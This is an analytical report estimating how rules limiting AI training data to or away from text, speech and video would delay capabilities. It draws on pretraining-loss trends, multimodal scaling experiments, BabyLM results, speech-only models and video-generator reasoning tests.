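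Estimates for other modalities depend heavily on how software splits them into tokens. OpenAI declared more than a million hours of video for GPT-6 Astra. If a model processed one frame per second at 256 tokens per frame, a million hours would come to about 0.9 trillion tokens. At 24 frames per second it would be 22 trillion, though most frames are nearly identical to the one before and add little. A billion images, the lower end of the range that both OpenAI and Anthropic declared, would come to about 0.26 trillion tokens at 256 tokens per image. These figures cover only the data each company used, which is a small part of what exists.

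Under a text-only rule, a developer would lose images and videos but no text, so the text calculation gives a delay of zero for abilities that a model can learn from text alone. The delay would be longer if developers ran out of good text and had planned to replace it with video. The model's average loss is a poor measure of the effect of a narrow restriction on biological sequences, because removing a tiny share of the tokens would hardly change the average but might remove most of the model's ability to design a protein.

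### Substitutes for the missing text

Code can replace some of the prose in training data. Muennighoff and colleagues filled up to half of a training corpus with Python code and saw no decline on language tasks. Scores on two of the tasks, one of them a reasoning test, rose as soon as they added code. They suggest doubling a corpus by adding code and then training on it four times, which they expect to work about as well as having eight times as much unique text. If they are right, a developer could lose seven eighths of its prose with little harm, as long as the restriction didn't cover code. A restriction on all text would cover it.

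Even many hours of recorded speech contain relatively few words. The sentence about water boiling on a mountain takes about three seconds to say and is about ten tokens long, which works out to 12,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, a million hours of continuous speech would yield 12 billion tokens, about a tenth of one percent of the 10 trillion that Anthropic and OpenAI each declared as a minimum. A developer would need more than 800 million hours of speech to replace 10 trillion tokens of text with transcripts.

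Synthetic data has no such limit on quantity, because a model can write as much as its owner will pay for. But a model trained on that text may not learn anything new. Chai and Xiong tested a very simple kind of variation, in which software splits the same words into different tokens on each pass. It helped only when they repeated the text many times. Paraphrasing changes the text more, but a model cannot add a fact it has never learned.

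Two kinds of synthetic data avoid this problem. The first is text from models trained on the full corpus before a rule took effect. These models could write textbooks full of the material the rule removed, so a text restriction would have little effect unless it also covered the output of older models. The second is material that can be checked outside the model, such as programs and proofs. A developer can run the programs, verify the proofs by computer, and keep only the attempts that succeed, which gives the next model information that was not in the original text. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, and its results are the best evidence that developers can gain capability without more human text.

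### The acceleration in pretraining

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models as the average loss per token on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he does not know which ones.

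*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

This gives a second way to convert lost text into delay. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a 0.5% rise in loss when they cut a model's unique text by three quarters and trained on the rest four times. On a loss of 0.8, a rise of 0.5% is 0.004. At the old rate, OpenAI would have needed more than nine weeks to make up that difference, and at the new rate it would need about nine days. The comparison is loose because one measurement used web pages and the other used code, but it shows that the delay depends strongly on the speed of progress. If the new rate lasts, a given rise in loss will cause about a seventh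 of the delay it would have caused before.

Whether the acceleration will last depends on what caused it. OpenAI attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only a smaller part to automation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum user gw proposed a similar but less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and unused compute all at once. On this account, the steep line shows a company catching up and should not be extended far into the future. Pachocki thinks further acceleration is possible, with many fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

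The measurements are also somewhat uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. thezvi also mentions that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the shape of the curve might be an artifact, but thinks this is unlikely. Microsoft has since reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on the same test with the same tokens, so at least one other company has reached a similar level.

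A data cap would have prevented little of the newest models' improvement if OpenAI mainly found better ways to learn from the text it already had, but more if it mainly trained larger models on much more text. A balanced run needs twice the text for every fourfold increase in compute. OpenAI's record contains no figures for training data, so we cannot tell from the acceleration alone how well a cap would work.

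### Gains that need no new text

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and so does every calculation above. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki, compares loss with a capability index that combines results from many tests. The Chinese technology site IT之家 lists the figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
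| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The o1 and o3 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps. They score 15.5 and 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their pretraining loss is almost the same. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had clearly better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A prediction based on the models' training text and the scaling law would have ranked them in the wrong order.

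According to thezvi's reading of OpenAI's record, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Epoch AI found that capabilities began to rise faster around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure comes from a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

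A cap on text would leave these gains available and give developers a reason to pursue them. Kaplan makes the same objection to a limit on pretraining loss, arguing that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the time to find better training methods.

Reinforcement learning still needs a good model to start from, because it can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces. Pachocki writes that GPT-4, at a loss of about 0.91, could already use written-out reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. A text restriction severe enough to keep every developer above that loss might therefore have delayed reasoning models too. A restriction adopted now would come too late to do this, unless it also stopped developers from building on their existing models.

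## Experiments that train one model on text and vision together

In controlled experiments, training on images and video has done little to improve a model's language ability, while training on text has improved almost every visual ability that researchers measured. If this holds for larger models, a rule allowing only text in training would delay AI's visual skills but hardly delay its language skills, while a rule restricting text would delay both. Most of the evidence comes from researchers at Meta and Apple, who trained many small models on different mixtures of data. However, at least one developer of a much larger model has reported that visual training raised the model's scores on text-only tests.

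### Why the starting point matters

If a model with a language backbone can explain a circuit diagram, it may have learned all of its physics from text or some of it from images. Testing the finished model cannot show which. A cleaner experiment is to train two models from random parameters, one on text and the other on text plus images, and compare them.

Starting from a trained language model can give a multimodal model a large head start. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained from scratch on images and text with one initialized from DCLM-1B, a language model already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens. The model trained from scratch caught up on image captions after fewer than 100 billion tokens, but needed up to a trillion to catch up on plain text and on documents that mix text with pictures. Plain text made up only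 10% of the standard training mixture, which probably explains much of the difference.

The two Meta studies described below trained their models from scratch, except for the vision encoder. They normally used SigLIP 2, which other researchers had trained on images paired with text, so some knowledge of language may have entered through the encoder. Both teams therefore repeated some experiments with raw pixels and no encoder, and the main patterns stayed the same.

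### Adding vision to a fixed amount of text

Tong and colleagues trained one model on 520 billion tokens of web text and others on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. One of these multimodal models was trained on video without text, another on web images with captions, and a third on both, plus recordings of movement through a scene labeled with the actions taken. The multimodal models had 2.3 billion parameters, with 1.5 billion active for each token. Text and image tokens shared attention layers, which combine information across tokens, but had separate feed-forward layers, which process each token individually.

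Adding visual data barely changed perplexity on text. On held-out web text, the model trained with raw video did slightly better than the text-only model, the one trained with all the data did slightly worse, and the one trained with captioned images did worst. On a second text collection less similar to the training data, all the multimodal models did a little worse than the text-only model.

Tong and colleagues attribute the rise in perplexity to the captions rather than the pictures. Captions are unusual writing, and adding billions of them changes the mix of text the model learns from. To test this explanation, the team measured how much captions from three sources differed from ordinary web text, and found that perplexity rose more with the sources that differed more. Three sources are too few for a firm conclusion, but the explanation also fits the result for raw video, which has no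 captions and did not raise perplexity on web text.

This comparison favored the multimodal models, which trained on about twice as many tokens as the text-only model. Under a text-only rule, a developer could spend the same compute on more text or a larger model. Tong and colleagues also compared models across a range of compute budgets, up to 10²¹ operations. At the top of that range, their standard multimodal model reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for a text-only model. They then repeated the comparison with a mixture of experts, a design that processes each token with only a small part of the network. This time the text-only model did better, at 12.0 against 12.3.

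These differences can be roughly converted into time. Shukor and colleagues found that loss on text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.042. By that formula, going from 13.6 to 13.3 has the same effect as using about 23% more compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the earlier estimate for lost text, developers would make up the difference in just over two months. For the mixture of experts, the same calculation puts the text-only model about two and a half months ahead. A text-only rule would therefore slightly delay language ability in one design and slightly speed it up in the other, so the effect is probably close to zero at this scale.

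According to The Decoder's *LLM text data is drying up, but Meta points to unlabeled video*, the Meta team sees video as the next big source of training data. The team's experiments show that developers can add a great deal of video without harming a model's language ability. But every model was trained on the same amount of text, so the experiments cannot show whether video could replace text that a developer had lost.

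### What text does for vision

In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, researchers added text to a fixed amount of visual data, and visual data to a fixed amount of text. The fixed amount was 50 billion tokens, and they added up to 200 billion tokens of the other kind. When they added text to visual data, scores rose on every group of visual tests. They rose most on reading text and charts in images, and on answering science and mathematics questions about pictures. Scores on basic perception, such as counting objects or judging which is closer, rose more steadily but by less.

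Some of this is unsurprising, because the tests ask questions in words, and a model that understands the questions better will score higher even if its vision is no better. But text also helped the models generate images without a written prompt, so better language understanding cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers suggest that models learn some of the structure of images from text, which fits other evidence that models gain some visual knowledge from text alone.

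Vision data helped language much less than text helped vision. When the researchers added images with captions to a fixed 50 billion tokens of text, scores on language tests fell slightly. They attributed this mainly to the wording of the captions, as Tong and colleagues had done. Training the model to generate images from captions caused small fluctuations in its language scores but no clear rise or fall.

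Tong and colleagues also tested how well general data can replace specialized data. They trained one model on 100 billion tokens of questions and answers about images, and others on 20 billion tokens of these plus 80 billion of plain text, raw video or captioned images. All the mixed models did better than the first, even the one whose extra data was only plain text.

They found something similar in navigation. The model is given four frames from a robot's camera and a movement command, and has to predict what the camera will see next. Replacing half of 100 billion tokens of navigation data with general data improved the model's planning, and raw video helped most. In a separate test with 200 billion tokens, they varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%, and performance was already close to its best at 1%.

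These results suggest that a ban on robot recordings alone would do little to delay navigation skills unless it was almost complete. A text-only rule would be much more effective because it would also remove the general video. However, Tong and colleagues tested only short routes for a wheeled robot and did not try tasks that require hands.

### Replacing text with images

The best evidence about restricting text comes from training runs in which more text meant less visual data. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained each model on a trillion tokens and varied the share of text from 10% to 90%, with the rest split evenly between describing images and generating them. The table shows five of the nine mixtures. Language accuracy is the average over 11 standard tests, and visual understanding is the average over 16.

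| Share of text | Perplexity on text | Language accuracy | Visual understanding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 19.27 | 41.9% | 32.7 |
| 30% | 16.73 | 45.0% | 35.0 |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.6% | 37.0 |
| 70% | 15.68 | 47.0% | 38.1 |
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.1% | 35.8 |

Images were a poor replacement for text. The model trained with 10% text was more than six points less accurate on language than the model trained with 90% text. It also scored lower on visual understanding, despite having nine times as much visual data. Visual understanding was best with 70% text and 30% visual data. The visual data included caption text, so a strict text restriction would probably have done more harm than the table suggests.

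By the same formula as before, making up the difference in perplexity between 90% text and 10% text would take about six times as much compute. If efficiency triples each year, developers would need about 20 months to gain that much, compared with the 5 to 13 months estimated earlier for a developer who loses 90% of the text and trains on the rest ten times. These estimates are imprecise and come from different models, but they suggest that a developer short of text should repeat it before turning to pictures.

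A text-only rule would move a developer toward the bottom of the table, where language ability is highest. At a fixed budget, visual data takes the place of text, so banning visual data could slightly speed up progress in language if the developer has enough text to replace it. A developer that has run out of good text would gain less.

### Blank images and random noise

A small improvement in perplexity does not mean that a model has learned anything about the world from images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* trained models on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of images, ranging from single solid colors to real photographs, and compared each with a model trained on the text alone.

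| Images added to the text | Change in text perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| Solid colors | −0.211 |
| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

The images with no content helped language most, and the photographs made it worse. Similarly, meaningless text, in which each word was one letter repeated a few times, helped image generation more than real web text did.

The researchers attribute this to two opposing effects. Learning a second task can improve the parts of the network that both tasks share, but a hard task also uses up capacity that the first one needs. Solid colors take almost no capacity, so only the benefit remains. If this explanation is right, a larger network might have room for both tasks, and photographs might then help language as well, but the experiment did not test this.

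The video result conflicts with the small gain that Tong and colleagues found. The two studies used different video collections and very different amounts of data, and either could explain the disagreement. Chance could also explain it. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* ran all its experiments from the same random starting point, so it doesn't measure how much results vary between otherwise identical runs, and a difference of 0.05 may be due to chance.

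The design of the network mattered more than the choice of images. The researchers trained models on solid-color images and the simple repeated-letter text, and varied which parts of the network the two modalities shared. When text and images shared every layer, language perplexity was 0.272 higher (worse) than in a text-only model. When each modality had its own feed-forward layers, perplexity was 0.211 lower than in the text-only model. When they shared nothing, the images made almost no difference. Older reports that images damage language ability may therefore reflect poor network designs, which developers can fix.

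### Introducing vision late

A temporary text-only rule would force every developer to finish a language model before adding images. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* tested the effect of this order by training models on a trillion tokens each, with images introduced either at the start or after 200, 400, 600 or 800 billion tokens of pure text. The later the images came, the worse the models did on nearly all visual tests. Language performance improved a little with the extra text, but hardly at all beyond 600 billion tokens.

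Models that started on images later also saw fewer of them, which explains part of the visual decline. Once images were introduced, half the tokens were visual, so a model that saw them from the start got 500 billion visual tokens, while one that first trained on 800 billion tokens of text got only 100 billion. To remove this difference, the researchers ran a second experiment in which every model got the same 200 billion tokens of mixed training after its text-only phase. They found that longer text training left the visual parts of the network less active. These models also paid less attention to the image when they answered questions about one or generated one. The researchers call this "vision laziness" and suggest that a strong language model can often guess the answer from the words of a question, so training does less to make it use the image.

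They also trained larger models, with 13.5 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. One model trained on both text and images from the start. Another trained only on text for the first 60% of training, then received the same total amount of visual data, concentrated in the remaining 40%.

| Model | Language accuracy | Visual understanding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half text, images from the start | 52.9% | 41.4 |
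| Half text, images after 60% of training | 51.8% | 40.7 |
| 70% text, images from the start | 54.3% | 43.1 |

Introducing images late lowered the language score by about one point and the vision score by less than one. The lower language score might mean that early images help, but it could also come from the late model ending its training on a lot of visual data. The model with more text did best on both measures, which is consistent with the smaller experiments. None of the large models learned from text alone, so these runs show how to combine text and vision but not what a developer would lose without vision.

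*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes a similar test. Moonshot's researchers gave three models the same total amounts of text and visual data but introduced the visual data at the start, halfway through, or after 80% of training. The model that had visual data from the start scored 45.5 on text knowledge, against 43.9 and 43.1 for the others. Differences in text reasoning and code were smaller, and the model that got visual data halfway through led in text reasoning by 0.1 points.

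Despite these results, Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by taking Kimi K2, a finished language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, and training it on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. Apparently the company thought that having a ready-made language model outweighed the benefits of starting with images. Developers under a temporary text-only rule could therefore build on their language models as soon as the rule ended, and the resulting models' vision would probably be only slightly worse than if they had been trained on images all along.

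### Whether vision changes the pace of improvement

The small effects measured so far could become large if multimodal models improved faster than text-only models as developers added compute. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models to study how multimodal models scale. The main models had 0.3 to 4 billion parameters and trained on 250 million to 400 billion tokens. Averaged over text, captions and mixed documents, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.049, which is close to the published figure of −0.048 for the text-only GPT-3.

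The two numbers are almost the same, so training on images does not seem to change the rate at which models improve. But they come from different test data, and Shukor and colleagues did not train a matching set of text-only models. Tested on text alone, their multimodal models had an exponent of −0.042, which would mean they improved slightly more slowly than GPT-3 if the test data were comparable.

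Vision changes how much data a large model needs. Tong and colleagues worked out the best way to divide a growing compute budget between model size and data. For language, the ideal number of tokens grows as compute to the power of 0.53, close to the usual even split, but for vision the exponent is 0.63, so more of the budget should go into data. This difference matters more as models grow. If text and visual data are in balance for a model with a billion parameters, a model with a trillion parameters would need 51 times as much visual data relative to text.

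With a mixture of experts, the exponents were closer together, at 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. The same calculation then gives a factor of about 10 instead of 51. Most of the largest models now use a mixture of experts, so the factor of 10 is probably the better guide.

Shukor and colleagues found nearly the same exponent for captions as for plain text, but they measured a different task. Their models produced only text, so the team measured how well a model predicts a caption after seeing the picture, while Tong and colleagues measured how well a model generates the picture. The greater need for data seems to come from predicting images, which a robot must also do to foresee the results of its actions. A cap on video could therefore delay such skills more as models grow, even if it had no effect on language.

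### Claims that visual training improves text ability

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Moonshot. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the company used reinforcement learning to train the model on tasks that require sight, such as counting objects, reading charts, and solving science and mathematics problems that depend on a picture. The model's scores on three text-only tests then rose.

| Text-only test | Subject | Before | After |
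| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many fields | 84.7% | 86.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| LongBench v2 | Questions about long documents | 56.7% | 58.9% |

Kimi K2.5 is far larger than any model in the controlled experiments, and these tests are much harder, so the result deserves some weight. But the report compares the model only with itself before the visual training, not with a version that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on written problems. Practice on science problems could well make a model better at science, whether or not the problems have pictures. The 2.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond is also small, equal to about four of the test's 198 questions.

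Moonshot's researchers think visual training made the model more reliable on questions that involve extracting structured information, as counting and reading documents do. Developers could probably teach much of that skill with tables and written records. If so, under a text-only rule they would have to write new exercises but would lose very little capability.

The same report also has evidence that training on text can help a model work with images. Before the reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using only text. This was enough for the model to start using software tools to examine images. Adding visual examples designed by people made it worse at such tasks, possibly because there were too few good ones.

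*See the Text* (2025) reports another gain, from a model with 3 billion parameters that could already handle images. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on instructions in ordinary text and another on pictures of written instructions, then tested both on plain text. The copy trained on pictures improved more on all five tests and needed far fewer input tokens. The pictures contained only writing, so they could not have taught the model anything about the physical world. The result is more relevant to a restriction on text data, because it suggests that a model can learn from images of text at least as well as from text files.

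Visual training might also have benefits that don't show up at first in a language test. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* used simple computer-generated scenes and removed one concept, such as the color yellow, from either the questions about images or the images that the model learned to generate. A model that had learned to draw yellow objects but had never seen yellow in a question could not answer questions about it. Once such questions were added to its training, it learned to answer them faster than a model that had never seen yellow at all. Images could conceivably prepare a model for later training in reasoning in the same way, but this experiment involved colors and shapes, so it is weak evidence for that.

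### Learning language from as few words as a child

Children learn to talk from far fewer words than any commercial model is trained on, and they can see and touch what people are talking about. If images can make up for missing text, the effect should be easiest to find when text is very scarce. BabyLM, a yearly research competition, offers a test of this because competitors train language models on human-sized amounts of data, up to 100 million words (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

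Images have not helped much so far. The first competition had a "loose" category that allowed data other than language. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that entries in this category tended to do worse than those in the strictest one, whose models trained only on a smaller set of text. The second competition added a category for models trained on text and images. No entry in that category beat the organizers' baseline models, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024).

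Competition entries differ in many ways at once, so a controlled comparison is more informative. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) compared versions of one model trained on 10 million or 100 million words, with and without images. It found that images sometimes improved grammar slightly at 10 million words but gave no consistent advantage at 100 million. The researchers also checked whether the few gains came from the model matching words to the things in view when people use them, as children are thought to do, and concluded that this was unlikely.

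Later work suggests that better methods could improve these results somewhat. *Looking to Learn* (2025) describes a model that adjusts how much it relies on the image for each word. It learned without explicit instruction to rely more on images for words such as nouns and verbs, and more on the surrounding text for grammatical words. It matched or beat other multimodal models. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* confirms that multimodal models do worse on tests of grammar, and reports that averaging their parameters with those of a text-only model reduces the problem.

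The organizers of the first BabyLM competition concluded that current networks are bad at learning from several kinds of data at once. Images may still contain a lot of useful information about language that nobody has yet found a good way to extract. A text restriction would give developers a strong reason to look for one. Until they find it, the BabyLM results suggest that images could not make up for having very little text.

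### Small models and easy tests

All the controlled experiments used models that are small by current standards. Kimi K2.5 has about 77 times as many parameters as the largest model in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* and was trained on about 15 times as much data, counting the training of Kimi K2. The paper predicts that its main findings will hold in larger models, but it mentions one way in which they might not. A very large model that has learned to generate images might use this ability to simulate physical events before it answers a question. Vision might then begin to help with reasoning, an effect that small models could not show.

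The 11 language tests behind the accuracy figures are also very different from research. They cover things like trivia, everyday common sense and school science, and even the best model scored only 54% on them. Such a model could not design an experiment or prove a new theorem, so the results are not direct evidence of whether images help with these tasks. The experiments also stopped after pretraining or a short round of fine-tuning on images, without any reinforcement learning.

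A direct test would require two models as large as those leading companies use, one trained on text alone and the other on text and images, with the same compute and the same reinforcement learning. Researchers could then give both models research problems that involve no images. The text-only model would cost about as much as the other, and a company has little commercial reason to pay for it.

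## Experiments that train without text

A complete ban on text would probably delay general-purpose AI by several years, and possibly by more than a decade. Speech is the most obvious substitute because it carries the same language, but current methods learn from it very inefficiently. The best speech-only model learns about as much from 6 million hours of recordings as a text model does from transcripts of 60,000 hours. Models trained on video without captions have learned to play a board game and predict simple physical events, but they haven't learned anything like mathematics or programming.

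The ban considered here is stricter than any rule anyone has proposed. It covers computer code, captions, transcripts, pictures of writing and the output of existing language models. If developers could turn speech or page images back into text, they would lose much less.

### Learning grammar from sound

In *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, Cuervo and Marxer (2024) were the first to measure how fast the language skills of speech-only models improve with compute. They trained more than 50 models, with 20 million to 823 million parameters, on a collection of 160,000 hours of English speech. A separate network first turned the sound into 25 units per second, each from a list of 500, and the models learned to predict the next unit. The researchers compared these models with Pythia, a family of text models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

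The grammar test uses pairs of sentences such as "dogs eat meat" and "dogs eats meat". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The best speech model scored 61.3% and the largest Pythia model scored 80.0%.

Before the scores began to level off, they rose in proportion to compute raised to a power, 0.066 for text and 0.021 for speech. Ten times as much compute therefore multiplies a text model's score by 10^0.066, or about 1.16. A speech model needs 10^(0.066/0.021), or about 1,400, times as much compute for the same improvement. The gap grows with the size of the improvement. An improvement that takes 100 times as much compute for a text model takes 10^6.28, or almost 2 million, times as much for a speech model.

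The table gives the same calculation for two tests in which the model hears a short story and has to choose the right ending.

| Test | Exponent for text | Exponent for speech | Increase a speech model needs when a text model needs 10 times the compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammar | 0.066 | 0.021 | 1,400 times |
| True ending or one from another story | 0.039 | 0.025 | 36 times |
| True ending or a plausible wrong one | 0.046 | 0.017 | 500 times |

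Cuervo and Marxer warn that extrapolating from these results gives too optimistic a picture of speech. Scores level off as they approach their maximum, and the Pythia models were trained on more text than was ideal for their size, which made text look less efficient than it is. But the estimated penalty could also be too high. In Apple's *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models* (2026), Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues point out that Cuervo and Marxer used the same training settings at every scale, which tends to hold larger models back.

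### Apple's attempt to scale up

People in conversation say about three words per second, which is about four text tokens. Apple's system represents each second of sound as 80 frames, so it has to process about 20 frames for every text token's worth of speech. The company collected 7 million hours of English conversation for its main experiments. Those recordings contain about 100 billion text tokens' worth of language, spread over 2 trillion frames. DeepSeek-V4's text corpus has more than 300 times as many tokens. Conversation also contains less knowledge per word than an encyclopedia or a textbook.

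Apple's researchers tested whether a different training method would help. Their models, which had up to about 11.5 billion parameters, were given ten seconds of speech and generated the next 30 seconds by gradually removing noise, instead of predicting units from a fixed list. The results improved predictably with compute, but the overall trend was similar to that of older speech models.

They then trained a model with 16 billion parameters on tens of millions of hours of speech in several languages. It could produce emotional conversations between several speakers, but they did not stay coherent for long. The model still relied partly on text, because it received some of its input through Whisper, a speech recognition model that OpenAI had trained on speech paired with text. A model without this help would probably have done no better.

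Ramapuram and colleagues estimate, from tests of vocabulary, grammar and meaning, that existing speech-only models have about the language ability of a three- to four-year-old child. They consider scaling such models further impractical with current compute and data, unless someone finds a better way to represent or model speech. They suggest adding text instead.

### Meta's smaller gap

Seven months later, *GSLM2*, by Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues at Meta (2026), reported a much better way to represent speech. Most earlier systems took their units from a single layer of a speech network, but some layers preserve exact sounds and others contain more information about words and meaning. The team took units from six layers and trained a language model to predict all six streams together. They also trained text models of about the same size on transcripts of the same recordings, so that each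 speech model and its text counterpart learned from the same language.

Their largest models had 6.5 billion parameters and trained on 6 million hours of conversation. An older kind of speech model would have needed roughly 10,000 times as much data to match the text model's average score on vocabulary, grammar and story topics. GSLM2 would need about 100 times as much. It also used five times as much compute as the text model.

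Error was proportional to the hours of data raised to the power of −0.073 for text, −0.060 for GSLM2 and −0.040 for the older speech model. If a text model needs ten times the data for a given reduction in error, GSLM2 needs about 16 times and the older model about 67 times. These figures are not directly comparable with Cuervo and Marxer's, which relate scores to compute rather than error to data, but speech models are clearly catching up with text models.

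How close training on sound has come to training on text depends on the test. The table compares 1.2-billion-parameter models trained on the same 60,000 hours of audiobooks, either as sound or as text.

| Test | GSLM2 | Text model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real or invented word | 79.3% | 83.8% |
| Grammar | 71.8% | 71.5% |
| True ending or one from another story | 84.5% | 89.2% |
| True ending or a plausible wrong one | 57.6% | 54.6% |
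| Right form of a word, such as "sleep" or "sleeping" | 78.5% | 94.2% |
| Agreement, such as singular subject with singular verb | 69.9% | 85.4% |

GSLM2 matches the text model on the general grammar test but is more than 15 points behind on the last two tests, which also measure grammar. Higuchi and colleagues found that flaws in the synthetic voices could bias parts of the general test, so the last two tests, which are newer, may be more reliable.

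The text model did barely better than chance at telling the true ending from a plausible wrong one. This suggests that the problem with speech at this scale is partly that the recordings contain too little language, which transcribing them would not solve. The largest GSLM2 model reached 63.2% on this test. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-Realtime-2, commercial models that learned from text as well as speech, scored above 99%. The comparison is not exact, because they answered a direct question instead of assigning probabilities, but the difference is large for a test of everyday common sense.

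### What text adds to speech

Few developers have tried to build large speech models without text. According to *Scaling Spoken Language Models with Syllabic Speech Tokenization* (2025), practically all modern speech models trained on millions of hours start from a text model or include text in their training. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) still gave the weak language ability of speech-only models as a reason to add text.

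In *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models*, Chou, Zhou and Livescu (2026) measured what text contributes by training matched models on speech alone, on text alone, and on speech accompanied by a stream of text. Adding text made the generated speech much more coherent in meaning but hardly changed its short-range sound patterns, which the speech-only model had already learned well. The model trained on both was slightly worse at keeping the same voice.

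All of these models started from a small pretrained text model, so even the speech-only version had some knowledge from text. A version trained from random parameters might have been further behind. The results suggest that a text ban would do little to delay realistic voices but would make it much harder to build a model that produces speech with worthwhile content.

### Learning from video without captions

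Vision models can learn a lot without any captions. Meta's DINO models learn from images by producing matching numerical representations for different views of the same picture. They can recognize objects after further training on a small set of labels. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video to predict how a scene will develop. After additional training on some recordings of a robot, it can plan simple movements such as picking up an object and putting it somewhere else.

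*VideoWorld* (Ren, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could learn rules and strategy from video. The researchers turned 10 million games of Go on a small 9-by-9 board into sequences of pictures and trained a model with 300 million parameters to predict what would come next. A separate small network then worked out the model's move from the picture the model had generated. The model's moves were legal 99.7% of the time, and it played slightly better than a version of the Go engine KataGo set to the level of a strong (5-dan) human player.

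How well the model played depended heavily on how it represented changes on the board. A model of the same size trained on plain video was only about as good as the 1-dan version of KataGo. Ren and colleagues added a short code that summarized how the board would change over the next few moves. This raised the model's rating from 1998 to 2317, about the same as the 2308 of a model trained on written lists of moves.

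However, the expertise in the videos came from KataGo, which had played some of the games and replaced the moves in the human games with better ones. A smaller model trained on the original human moves found the best move 35% of the time, compared with 76% when trained on the corrected games. KataGo had become strong through reinforcement learning, by playing against itself, which a text ban would not prevent. That method works in Go because the rules determine who has won, but most intellectual work has no such scoring system.

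Ren and colleagues also trained the model to control a simulated robot arm. With extra training data, it successfully turned a light on or off in 94% of attempts, almost as often as a model that had learned from labeled actions. This part of the experiment did use some text, because the model received instructions in words, such as "go push the red block right".

No model trained only on images or video without captions has shown any real ability in mathematics, programming or written argument. This is partly because much of the relevant material is hard to see. For example, a video of someone proving a theorem mostly shows a person sitting still, unless it also shows what they write.

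### Video generators that solve puzzles

Some commercial video generators seem to reason. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), researchers gave Google's Veo 3 a picture of a maze and checked frame by frame whether it moved a red circle to the goal without crossing a wall. *Reasoning via Video* (2025) also uses mazes and reports that video models do better with more compute when answering, as language models do.

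*Thinking with Video* (Tong, Mou and colleagues, 2025) compared OpenAI's Sora 2 with language models that can read images. Sora 2 solved 13% of the paper's mazes, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved none. It also did better than all three at judging geometry by eye, for example when drawing the path of a reflected ray of light.

Sora 2 gave the right spoken answer to 92% of a set of competition mathematics problems. But when the researchers checked 115 questions it had answered correctly, only 14% of the videos showed a complete and correct solution. They suspected that a language model was solving the problems beforehand, because such products often use one to rewrite the user's request before the video generator receives it. They could not turn off this rewriting in Sora 2, but they could in a similar product, Wan 2.5, which correctly answered 78% of a set of school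 mathematics problems with rewriting and none without it.

Other tests gave conflicting results on what the generators can do. In *MMGR* (2025), every video model scored zero on Sudoku and at most 11% on mathematics, although Veo 3 scored 60% on short-range navigation. In *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025), Veo 3 solved every Sudoku. But each model in that study attempted only 75 tasks of five kinds, so probably only about 15 were Sudokus, and they may have been easier than those in *MMGR*.

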